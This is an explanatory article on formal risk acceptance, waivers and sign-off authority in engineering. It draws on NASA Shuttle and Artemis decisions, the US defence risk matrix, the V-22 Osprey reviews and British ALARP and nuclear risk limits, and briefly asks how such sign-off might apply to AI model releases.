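# Formal risk acceptance, waivers and sign-off authority in safety-critical engineering, and their use for AI release decisions

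## What it means to accept a risk formally

Formal risk acceptance means making a written decision to proceed despite a known danger, signed by a named person with the authority to make it. Engineers and officials use it in aviation, defence, nuclear power, spaceflight and medicine, where a mistake can kill people. The document sets out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad that would be, what precautions are in place, and why the signer thinks the remaining risk is worth taking.

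The practice exists because almost no complex system is free of known hazards when it enters service. Engineers find some weaknesses too late to design them out, and others they cannot remove if the system is still to be worth building. For example, NASA, the US space agency, was already tracking 5,396 hazards on the Space Shuttle when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). For 4,222 of them, the failure of a part would mean the loss of the vehicle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, as it did whenever it could not redesign or replace the part. A board member told TIME that many waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some.

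People can decide to go ahead openly, or by default when the launch date arrives and nobody stops the work. NASA's current directive, *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), defines risk acceptance as a decision to accept the risk that remains after worthwhile precautions. Under this definition, the decision can be deliberate or not, depending on whether the decision-maker recognised the danger and took it into account. Formal acceptance is a deliberate decision that is also recorded.

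### The basic terms

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A chemical plant pumps hot, flammable solvent. Tests show that the seal around the pump's shaft wears out quickly above 80 °C. A better seal will take five months to make, and the managers want to keep the plant running until it arrives.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. In this example, it is a weak seal holding back flammable liquid. NASA describes a risk by the chain of events that leads to the harm, the likelihood of that chain, and its consequences. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the planned safety measures are in place. If the plant keeps the solvent cooler and fits a leak detector, the hazard is still there but the risk is smaller, and somebody has to accept or refuse this smaller risk.

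Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with authority, to go ahead despite a stated residual risk. The acceptance authority is the post whose holder may make that decision. At this plant, it is the site director. The risk owner may be someone else. The *Risk Owner* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces an international standard's definition: the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. At the plant, that could be the maintenance manager, who looks after the seal every week but cannot authorise the plant to run with it.

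Sign-off is a broader term for any named person's written approval that lets an activity proceed. A fitter who confirms in writing that a seal is correctly installed signs off on the work without accepting any risk on the plant's behalf.

A waiver is written permission not to meet a particular requirement. If the company's engineering standard calls for seals that last a year at working temperature, the pump needs a waiver from that standard. Waivers and risk acceptance overlap but are not the same. A waiver from a rule about paint colours may involve no danger, and a pump that meets every requirement can still be dangerous. When a waiver does involve danger, calling it a waiver can obscure the decision to accept a risk. NASA therefore treats any waiver that affects safety as a risk acceptance, even if the paperwork does not call it one. It applies the same rule when a project cancels a test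 it had promised, because dropping the test can also mean running a risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, such as "this pump can run safely for five months below 75 °C". The author then breaks the claim into smaller ones (the seal wears slowly at that temperature, the detector catches a leak in time), attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions the argument depends on. Because the claim includes the limits on use, the same case does not support running the pump at 90 °C or for another year. The person who signs must judge whether the argument is good enough, and anyone else can challenge it.

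It also has a built-in weakness, because an author asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In 1988, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, an expert committee reviewed the Shuttle's waivers and said that the written justifications seemed slanted towards proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. The Columbia board quoted this finding fifteen years later.

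### What a complete record contains

For the pump, a full acceptance record could fit on a page. The numbers are as invented as the pump.

| Part of the record | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The shaft seal wears quickly above 80 °C. If it fails, hot solvent could spray into the pump room and catch fire. |
| Likelihood and severity | About a 1 in 50,000 chance, over five months, of a fire that kills a worker. The true figure could be twice as high. |
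| Measures taken | Solvent kept below 75 °C; a leak detector that stops the pump; a weekly inspection with the pump off; nobody in the room while it runs. |
| Why not more | The better seal takes five months to make. The spare pump is older and leaks more often. |
| Criterion applied | Company rule: an added risk of death below 1 in 10,000 a year for any worker, with no reasonably practicable precaution left out. The estimate comes to about 1 in 21,000 a year. |
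| Signer | The site director, by name, with the date. |
| Agreement and dissent | The safety engineer agrees. The maintenance supervisor disagrees and thinks the detector will miss a slow leak. |
| Conditions and expiry | Valid for this pump and this type of seal, below 75 °C. Lapses after five months, or at once if an inspection finds unusual wear. |

Real forms come close to this. At NASA, the manager's signature must cover the technical case, the assumptions and constraints behind it, and the criteria and reasons for accepting the risk. NASA assigns each decision to one accountable individual, never a committee. Technical authorities, who are experts outside the project's chain of command, also sign and state whether they concur. The justification for accepting a safety risk must include a finding that the project has done everything practical to remove or reduce it.

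The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires the appropriate authority to accept a known risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it (text reproduced by the defence-purchasing reference site AcqNotes, 2017). The government then keeps the supporting documents, with a description of the exact version of the system, for as long as the system exists. A briefing from the industry association NDIA (2014) lists the data that a defence programme must hold on each hazard, including verification that the safety measures reduced the risk.

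The estimate of likelihood is often the weakest entry. The Columbia board found that many of the Shuttle's hazard reports rested on words such as "believed", or on the reasoning that experience from earlier flights made the hazard an accepted risk. Past success is poor evidence about rare disasters. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight has about a 60 per cent chance of completing 50 flights without one, and by then most people working on it will feel they have proof that it is safe.

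Expiry matters for a similar reason. More than 36 per cent of the Shuttle waivers for critical parts had gone ten years without review, long enough for parts to age and for the engineers who understood the original reasoning to leave. NASA now has each unit set an interval for rechecking the assumptions. Under the defence standard, a risk must be accepted again if accident reports or experience in service show that it is higher or lower than people thought.

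A record of a single accepted risk does not show the total risk. A hundred independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the crew, add up to roughly 1 in 100, but a manager who sees them one at a time may find each reasonable. NASA asks managers to track the combined effect of the risks they have accepted and to report every formal acceptance one level up so that somebody sees the sum. It does not want the full procedure for every minor risk. There is a practical basis for this restraint, since the Columbia board judged a system with more than 3,200 waivers exceedingly difficult to manage.

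### Four ways a dangerous system reaches use

Written acceptance is only one of the ways in which people end up exposed to a dangerous system, and the others need no signature.

Sometimes nobody knows of the danger, though the organisation may once have known. In 2022 NASA flew its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew, on a mission called Artemis 1, and the heat shield came back with material missing in more than 100 places. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that engineers found the cause after nearly two years of tests. Gas had built up inside the shield during a cooler phase of the descent, could not escape through the outer layer, and blew pieces of it off. This surprised the engineers, but Apollo engineers had known in the 1960s that the material needs to let gas through, and had designed for it. A slight change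 to the formula later altered how well it did so.

In other cases some people know about a risk and the decision-maker does not. During Columbia's last launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at two NASA centres wrote emails about their concerns and what they wanted to do next. The emails never reached the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. A 40-minute damage briefing at a lower level became a three-minute item on that team's agenda. Managers also turned down a request for images of the wing, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have proved it. The board considered this backwards, because in a dangerous operation the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that it is safe.

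A danger can also be common knowledge and never come up for decision. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and the board said these strikes had been "normalized". Two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. At the review before the next launch, NASA repeated old assessments and let the flight go ahead, for reasons the head of the Mission Management Team later called "lousy". That flight landed safely, and NASA did not discuss the strike at the review before Columbia's launch.

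The Osprey, a US military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, has had four fatal accidents since 2022, which killed 20 people. The US Government Accountability Office's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) lists 28 serious or medium risks in the aircraft's own systems that the programme knew about and had not resolved. Their median age was about nine years. The military services had not settled who was responsible for getting known risks fixed. Officials may well have signed for some of the 28, but a signature does little to protect the crew if nobody has the job of closing the risk. The Air Current quotes a Navy review of 12 unresolved Osprey risks, all rated catastrophic in severity but remote in likelihood. Six of the 12 had already happened, in 74 separate events in flight, three of them catastrophic, so a serious reassessment would probably have raised the likelihood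 rating.

The remaining way is to know the danger, decide to accept it and record the decision. The Osprey programme did this with six general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which it has accepted for the aircraft's whole life. Artemis 2, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, shows how much of such a decision can be public. NASA flew it with the heat shield design that had shed material on Artemis 1. Managers explained that they did not do more because the shield was already on the capsule and a new one would have delayed the mission by at least 18 months. As a safety measure, they chose a different descent path meant to let the gas escape, and an independent review team agreed with the analysis. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, dissented openly and wrote to the head of NASA that engineers did not fully understand the cause and could not reliably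 predict how the shield would behave. The crew came home safely, and in its first inspections NASA (2026) found much less material missing than after Artemis 1. That supports the engineers' account of the cause, but it does not settle whether the risk was small enough to take, for the same reason that 50 safe flights do not.

Formal acceptance is meant to turn unheard warnings and silently tolerated dangers into written decisions. Under a rule that nobody may be exposed to a risk until someone has signed to accept it, a worried engineer knows whom to warn, and the signer can't later claim ignorance of what the document says. The rule also keeps the system switched off if nobody acts, whereas without it the system would run. NASA treats a decision to move a project past a major milestone as acceptance of every risk the project has picked up by then, including those that nobody presented as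 a choice. Managers have to justify these implicit acceptances in the same way as explicit ones.

Formal risk acceptance only covers dangers that someone has recognised, so tests and investigation have to come first. A signature requirement could even discourage them, since a manager who would rather not sign for a danger has some reason not to look for it. Under a footnote in NASA's directive, a decision not to investigate a possible risk beyond a first rough look can itself amount to accepting it. A written decision also needs review to stay valid. Each of the Shuttle's waivers began as a decision to accept a particular weakness, but after ten years without review, it is doubtful that anyone was still making that decision.

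The question arises for AI because leading developers release models after publicly describing serious risks from them, including help for people who want to make weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems, so they cannot claim they were unaware of these risks. Their published safety frameworks set out tests and safeguards. A separate question is whether a named person accepts a stated residual risk in writing at release, or the model simply goes out on the launch date once testing ends.

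## How risk levels decide who may sign

In US defence programmes, the size of a risk determines which official may accept it. A programme manager can sign for a small risk, but a large one goes to the head of procurement for a whole military service. This stops a manager whose project is late from accepting a large risk alone. Engineers rate the risk using the system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) dates the standard's first version to 1969.

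### From hazard to signature

The Department of Defense's standard, *System Safety* (2012), first sorts accidents by severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical accident could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal accident could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less severe is negligible.

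Probability has five levels, from frequent to improbable, and a sixth for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Warnings, training and protective clothing cannot move a hazard to the sixth level. Each level has a description in words, and an appendix adds numerical bands as guidance. A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level.

| Probability (example band) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
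|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 up to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate policy, the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (DoD Instruction 5000.88, 2020), lists who may sign. The programme manager, who runs a single system, accepts medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who runs buying for a whole service, or to the equivalent official for the entire department.

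The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the right authority is willing to accept without further precautions, so any risk in the matrix can be accepted, though higher risks need a more senior signature. Other industries set numerical limits on the risk that can be accepted.

Risks must be accepted before exposure in tests as well as in operational use, and the lead systems engineer must document that this was done. For serious and high risks, a user representative at the same level as the acceptance authority must also formally concur beforehand. When a system enters service, the representative is a command that officially speaks for the future users, and for a test it is the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. NDIA (2015) explains that users need a way to block a risk they find unacceptable because they will face the danger, while the procurement officials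 will not. NASA's technical authorities also have to concur, but they judge the engineering, while the user representative speaks for the people at risk. These requirements cover only hazards in the system itself, so commanders can accept the risks of a particular operation without asking the procurement officials.

Each acceptance covers a stated configuration of hardware and software in a stated event, such as a flight test or entry into service, so one aircraft may need several acceptances of the same hazard. If new software, new users or a new mission raises the risk level, somebody has to accept the risk again.

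The 2023 change to the standard left this procedure in place. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change was meant to add the protection of civilians. It also updated the reference for acceptance authorities, which now points to the 5000 series of instructions, which includes 5000.88. The working group had considered replacing the standard with an industry one but decided against it, partly because the industry standard did not require approval before exposure. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 the group had listed 62 gaps in the military standard and was considering a new edition. The U.S. Air Force (2026) was still using the existing edition in a supplement dated May 2026.

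### How a lower estimate lowers the signature

In an invented example, a crack in a gear could bring down an aircraft. Engineers estimate that, without inspections, the chance of a fatal failure over the aircraft's life is 12 in a million. They assume that inspectors catch 90 per cent of cracks in time, which lowers the chance to 1.2 in a million. The severity is catastrophic and the probability is remote, so the risk level is serious. The programme executive officer therefore has to sign, and the users have to agree.

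If the engineers instead assume that inspectors catch 93 per cent, the estimate falls to 0.84 in a million, which counts as improbable. The risk is then medium, so the programme manager can sign alone.

The inspections may have improved, in which case a less senior person is the right one to sign. But cracks like this are rare, and few programmes would have enough data to distinguish 90 per cent from 93. The engineer who makes the estimate works for the programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule and has an obvious reason to prefer 93. Choosing the more hopeful of two defensible assumptions is enough to lower the level of sign-off required, without anyone lying.

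The choice of unit can matter even more. A programme may count probability per flight hour, per missile firing, per year of service or per lifetime of one item, as long as it documents the definition. A fatal failure with a 5 in 10 million chance per flight hour is classed as improbable, which makes the risk medium. If the aircraft flies 10,000 hours, the same failure has about a 1 in 200 chance over its life, which is classed as occasional and makes the risk high. Depending on the unit, the decision to accept the same hazard could go to the programme manager or to the most senior procurement official in the service.

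Rating hazards one at a time creates another gap. Suppose a system has twenty independent hazards, each of which could kill someone and each with an estimated probability of 9 in 10 million over the system's life. Every one of them is improbable, so the programme manager may accept all twenty. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 0.0000009)²⁰ ≈ 20 × 0.0000009 = 0.000018,

or about 1.8 in 100,000. A single hazard with that probability would be remote. It would need the programme executive officer's signature and the users' agreement. Senior officials may never notice the total, because programme reviews and decisions to put a system into service have to cover every serious and high risk but not the medium ones.

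A programme could create this situation by splitting its hazards. If a failure has a probability of 1.8 in a million and engineers list its two causes separately, at 0.9 in a million each, one serious risk becomes two medium ones. The programme could prevent this by also rating the combined risk and sending it to the office that signs for risks at that level.

### What is wrong with risk matrices, and what they are good for

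In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

The defence matrix has this fault, so it can send the larger of two risks to the more junior signer. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million is rated critical in severity and occasional in probability, which makes it a serious risk, with an average loss of $1,000. A 9 in 10,000 chance of losing $9 million is critical and remote, which makes it only a medium risk, although the average loss is $8,100. The top severity category also has no upper limit, so one death counts the same as twenty. A 1 in a million chance of killing one person is a serious risk, while a 9 in 10 million chance of killing twenty is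 a medium risk, even though the expected number of deaths is 18 times as high.

Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can do worse than chance when hazards' severity and probability move in opposite directions, as they often do, since severe accidents tend to be rarer than mild ones. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. The matrix rates a hazard low if both numbers are under 0.5, and medium if one is over 0.5. Suppose also that the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is then rated low, with a risk of 0.14, while a hazard at 0.6 and 0.15 is rated medium, with a risk of 0.09. In this example, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one.

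These are strong objections to using a matrix to rank hazards or divide up a safety budget. They matter less when the matrix is only used to decide who must look at a risk, because it doesn't have to order every pair correctly as long as the worst risks reach somebody senior. It is also quick enough to apply to hundreds of hazards. Rating a risk too low is much worse than rating it too high, because the senior official never sees an underrated risk, while an overrated one takes up little more than a meeting. A matrix used for escalation should therefore assign the higher level when the estimate is uncertain, and a sharp boundary at 1 in a million doesn't do that.

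The defence standard handles software better. It states that past data cannot supply the probability that a software function will fail, so engineers instead rate how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. These two ratings set the minimum analysis and testing. For the most critical software, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If any of this work is missing, they must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme manager must then either fund the work or prepare a formal assessment for the person authorised to accept high risks. Missing evidence therefore sends the decision to someone more senior, whereas an optimistic estimate of the probability would have let someone more junior sign.

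The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, uses its own version of the matrix for its safety decisions, set out in Order 8040.4, *Safety Risk Management Policy*. Under the 2017 revision, 8040.4B, the appropriate management official accepts a risk by authorising the operation without further precautions. In the defence ladder, by contrast, procurement officials accept the risk and users can object. Under the FAA matrix, a catastrophic hazard that is extremely improbable normally counts as medium risk, but it counts as high if a single failure, or one cause common to several failures, could bring about the disaster. To remove that rating, engineers have to change the design so that one failure can no longer cause the disaster, because a lower probability estimate does not change it.

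### The Osprey as a test of the system

The V-22 Osprey is a hard test of this procedure because the programme had identified and rated many of the aircraft's hazards. The US Government Accountability Office and Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Navy organisation that buys and maintains aircraft, each released a review of the V-22 on the same day in December 2025.

GAO counted 79 assessments of risks in the aircraft's systems since 2010. By June 2025 the programme had closed 45 of them, meaning it had put precautions in place and accepted the remaining risk. It was monitoring another 15 for trends. The other 19 were open, meaning it had identified the risk but not yet analysed it or put precautions in place. Of the 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft, 17 had gone without a full response for 6 to 14 years.

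The Osprey had 12 risks rated catastrophic and remote in NAVAIR's review, more than any other Navy aircraft, and another 16 rated catastrophic and improbable, according to The Air Current. Only the F-35 fighter had more unresolved catastrophic risks in total, and just two of the F-35's were rated remote. The Osprey's catastrophic risks were more than ten years old on average, according to WTOP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025).

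The programme rates these risks per flight hour, so "remote" means at least one catastrophe per million hours. If the ratings are right, the 12 remote risks add up to at least 12 per million hours. That total is still remote, because the band extends to one per thousand hours. In this case, even a rule requiring officials to rate the total would not have sent the decision to a more senior official. NAVAIR's review also acknowledged that the command enforces airworthiness standards strictly when it first certifies an aircraft, but does not regularly check how much risk has accumulated since.

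One of the 12 is the risk that impurities in the steel of the transmission gears will start cracks. The Air Current reported that NAVAIR had known about the danger for over a decade without telling the operators. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan after a gearbox failed, killing all eight people aboard. Engineering reports pointed to an impurity as the likely cause. The services grounded the fleet until March 2024, when the programme formally accepted the risk, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). Another gear failed in November 2024, but that aircraft landed safely.

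An assessment the following month estimated that cleaner steel would cut such failures by 85 per cent and still leave more than one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. If catastrophic failures fall in the same proportion, the rate before the change was at least 6.7 per million. Even an 85 per cent reduction would leave the rating at "serious", whereas in the invented example a 30 per cent lower estimate was enough to change the signer.

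The other well-documented case is hard clutch engagement, a fault in the drive between engine and gearbox. The programme first observed it in 2010 and rated its severity catastrophic and its probability remote. It redesigned the clutch and updated its procedures, but did not fully understand the fault and had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023. The fault caused a fatal Marine Corps crash in June 2022.

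In both cases the programme had recognised the hazard and rated it serious, but did not repair it in time. Officials told GAO that funding priorities had shifted, that the offices with the money had not always agreed to pay, and that nobody continuously reviewed the plans for each risk. An official with the authority to accept a risk may not have the budget to remove it. Crews may also not hear about the danger, even when a user representative has agreed to the risk acceptance. The investigation of the 2023 crash found that the programme office had not communicated its earlier gearbox assessments, which made it harder for the services to adapt their guidance and training.

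The procedure also left out much of what causes accidents. Of the 242 causes investigators reported for serious Osprey accidents, GAO classed 138 as human error in operating the aircraft and 73 as equipment failures. Units had raised maintenance workloads and inexperienced crews as top safety problems, but the programme office treated these as out of scope because each service manages its own people and training. Nobody rated these risks, so nobody was asked to accept them.

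In the programme's defence, undated U.S. Marine Corps briefing slides credit it with eliminating 29 catastrophic risks since 2006. Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, argues that the aircraft's long-run accident record is near the middle for US military aviation, and that poor funding, training and maintenance are raising accident rates across many fleets. GAO, which looked at a shorter period and counted less severe accidents as well as the worst, found that the Air Force's Osprey had the highest accident rate of 37 aircraft types in five of nine years. Laird's argument is relevant to whether the Osprey is unusually dangerous, but it does not explain why known catastrophic risks stayed unresolved for ten years.

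NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the Osprey is airworthy under its existing controls and said that the services were carrying out the review's 32 recommendations. Programme executive officers now have to review all their programmes' risks every year, and users are due an annual briefing on the open ones. By December 2025 technicians had begun installing vibration sensors on the gearboxes, and a redesigned clutch assembly was in testing. The programme expected the first full sets of gears made from cleaner steel in January 2026. Military Times' *V-22 Osprey at risk of more catastrophic mishaps, Navy review finds* (2025) reports that the review also called for a midlife upgrade of the aircraft and a steering board that would report to top officials each year. The Department of Defense agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but in July 2026 GAO still listed them all as open, including the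 one to settle who is responsible for resolving known risks on time.

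## How much risk is tolerable: ALARP and numerical limits

Under the US defence standard, a sufficiently senior official may accept any risk. British law instead requires an employer to keep reducing a risk until the burden of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit, and no one's sign-off removes that duty. Engineers call this requirement ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Regulators have also set numerical limits above which they regard a risk as too high to run, though most of these limits are policy rather than law.

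### The legal test

The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Court of Appeal ruled that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the sacrifice, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice, and the owner has to prove this. The Columbia board wanted the burden of proof to fall the same way at NASA.

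The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers in general to protect their workers, and other people whom their work puts at risk, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators treat this phrase and ALARP as the same test.

Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, usually compare an employer's precautions with "relevant good practice" rather than starting with a calculation, according to HSE's staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*. Relevant good practice means the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of work. An employer who prefers another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. If the technology is too new for good practice to exist, or the plant is unusually complex, the employer follows any good practice that does apply and then considers what more it could do. Only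 the hard cases need a formal comparison of costs and benefits.

The duty does not make a precaution compulsory just because a few careful companies have adopted it, and it does not always require an old plant to match a new one. HSE also accepts that a risk that is ALARP will sometimes hurt people, since only stopping the activity would remove the risk completely.

### Three regions of risk

The Edwards test sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous job could pass it if every further precaution were ruinously expensive. The economist John Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* traces the numerical limits to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992)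 and extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Region | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The employer must reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | The employer may run the risk if it is ALARP |
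| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The ALARP duty remains, but regulators do not normally press for more |

The upper limit for workers is high. Someone exposed to a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of dying from it. HSE puts the average worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident below 1 in 100,000, so the limit is more than a hundred times the average. Most employers are well below the limit, so the ALARP duty matters far more to them. The invented pump's risk, about 1 in 21,000 a year, is in the tolerable region. Its acceptance record therefore needed to show that the risk was below the upper limit and explain why the company could not do more to reduce it.

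These limits cover the risk to one person from all of an employer's activities over a year. US space launch rules also limit the risk to each member of the public, but they set the limit per launch.

Limits on individual risk can miss accidents that kill many people at once. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of releasing a gas cloud that would kill all 60 residents of one of four neighbouring streets, depending on the wind. Each resident's risk is then 1 in 16,000 a year, which is within the public limit. But the plant fails a separate criterion in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, under which a single accident that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

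### Working out what an employer must spend

Suppose a factory could install a ventilation system that would cut the yearly risk of death for 200 workers from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The system would last 20 years. The number of deaths it would be expected to prevent is

(0.00005 − 0.00002) × 200 × 20 = 0.12.

To compare this with the cost, the factory needs a monetary value for preventing a death. The Treasury publishes one for public spending decisions. Fingleton's review implies that it is about £2 million. The HS2 railway spent £100 million on a tunnel to protect 300 bats, or just over £300,000 a bat, which the review puts at a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life. Economists derive such values from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, so the figure isn't the price of any particular person's life.

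At £2 million per death prevented, the system's benefit is worth £240,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system if it cost more than that. Under the Edwards test, the factory may refuse to install it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the factory takes "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, it must install the system at any cost up to £720,000.

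The factor of three does not come from the law. HSE gives no formula and says only that the factor can be larger when the initial risk is larger. Fingleton reports that nuclear practice has been to use a factor of 10 at the top of the tolerable region and 1 at the bottom, which does not settle the values in between. If the factor rises linearly with the risk, it is about 1.4 for the factory's workers, and the most the factory has to spend is about £350,000. If it rises by the same multiple for each tenfold increase in risk, it is about 3.7, and the maximum is about £880,000. A £500,000 system would be compulsory only in the second case.

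An employer can also change the result of the test by how it groups precautions. Suppose better fans costing £50,000 would prevent 0.10 of the 0.12 deaths, and the rest of a larger scheme, costing £750,000, would prevent the other 0.02. The whole £800,000 scheme fails the test at a factor of three, but the fans alone pass easily because the factory would have to spend up to £600,000 to prevent 0.10 deaths. Inspectors therefore need to see the cost of each measure that the employer could take separately.

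The limits on individual risk must be applied alongside the calculation. Preventing 0.12 deaths has the same value whether the risk falls by 3 in 100,000 for 200 people or by 3 in 1,000 for two people. In the second case, however, the two people start with a risk above the upper limit for workers, so the employer cannot justify leaving it that high because protection is expensive.

### Numerical limits for nuclear plants

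The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, has set numerical boundaries between the three regions for its inspectors to use. The "basic safety level" marks the boundary of the unacceptable region, and the "basic safety objective" has marked that of the broadly acceptable region. A draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) renames the objective the "regulatory focus level".

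The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses numbers more narrowly, to help its staff decide whether the owner of an existing reactor may make a change that raises the risk, such as testing a pump less often. The main measure in its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, is core damage frequency, the yearly chance of an accident that severely damages the reactor's fuel. If a change adds less than 1 in a million to that chance, the NRC will normally consider it without a full calculation of the plant's total. If it adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the total must be below 1 in 10,000. The limits are ten times lower for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can get away.

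| Number | Yearly value | If the estimate is above it | If the estimate is below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK legal dose limits | 20 millisieverts (mSv) for a worker; 1 mSv for a member of the public | The operator is breaking the law | The operator must still reduce doses where reasonably practicable |
| UK basic safety level for accidents | 1 in 10,000 for the death of any one person; 1 in 100,000 for 100 or more deaths | ONR treats the risk as unacceptable and may restrict or close the plant | The operator must still show that the risk is ALARP |
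| UK regulatory focus level for accidents | 1 in 1,000,000 for any one person; 1 in 10,000,000 for 100 or more deaths | Inspectors may look for further improvements | Inspectors check that the estimate is credible but do not seek improvements |
| US limit on an increase in core damage frequency | 1 in 100,000 per reactor | The NRC does not normally consider the change | Staff may approve it if it also meets the guide's other conditions |

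Apart from the legal dose limits, basic safety levels have no legal force. ONR allows an old plant that exceeds a basic safety level to keep running if nothing reasonably practicable would reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce it as soon as possible.

Meeting the US limit on risk increases does not show that a reactor is safe, because the limit covers only the change in risk. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 30 in a million could add 4 in a million and stay within the limit. Ten such changes would more than double the original risk, so the guide also calls for considering their cumulative effect. Its other conditions protect safety margins and independent layers of defence, and require monitoring after the change. NRC staff used the guide in 2001, when they let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio postpone a shutdown for inspection.

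Yearly averages can hide short periods of high risk. Suppose a repair exposes a worker for three days to a risk that would amount to 1 in 100 if it lasted all year. Those three days add only about 1 in 12,000 to the worker's yearly risk, which is below the basic safety level for accidents, even though the risk during the repair was 100 times that level. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a justification that relies only on averaging or on the short duration. Inspectors should also be wary of an operator who keeps extending a "temporary" period because the work is late.

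### What is wrong with the numbers

One objection is that the numbers are more precise than the knowledge behind them. The factory's maximum of £720,000 depends on an estimate of small changes in a small risk, a value for a life and a factor that nobody has fixed. HSE acknowledges that such calculations involve many assumptions and treats the result as only one consideration. ONR likewise describes its numbers as an aid to judgement. This is a reasonable defence of using numbers, but relying on judgement makes the final decision harder to check, because a judgement that overrides a calculation may be recorded less clearly than the calculation.

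Outsiders may not be able to see the calculation either. Sizewell C, a new nuclear power station next to Sizewell B, will stand on a platform 7.3 metres above the reference level for British heights, which is close to mean sea level. *Sizewell C* (Scarr, 2026) quotes a statement that raising the platform to 8.8 metres would be grossly disproportionate, but the cost is blacked out, and nobody can check such a claim without it. Scarr also points out that the platform at Hinkley Point C, a sister station in Somerset, is 14 metres high. This is a weaker objection and proves little, because the tides at Hinkley are among the highest in the world.

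The value placed on a life can also be challenged. If the Treasury doubled it, the factory would have to spend twice as much to prevent the same 0.12 deaths. Some people object to setting any value, but employers imply one when they decide which precautions to buy, even if they refuse to state it. The gross disproportion factor partly addresses the concern that the value is too low, because it requires employers to spend more than the calculated benefit. HSE also considers public feeling about a risk, particularly in policy decisions and high-hazard industries, but has no rule for how much weight to give it.

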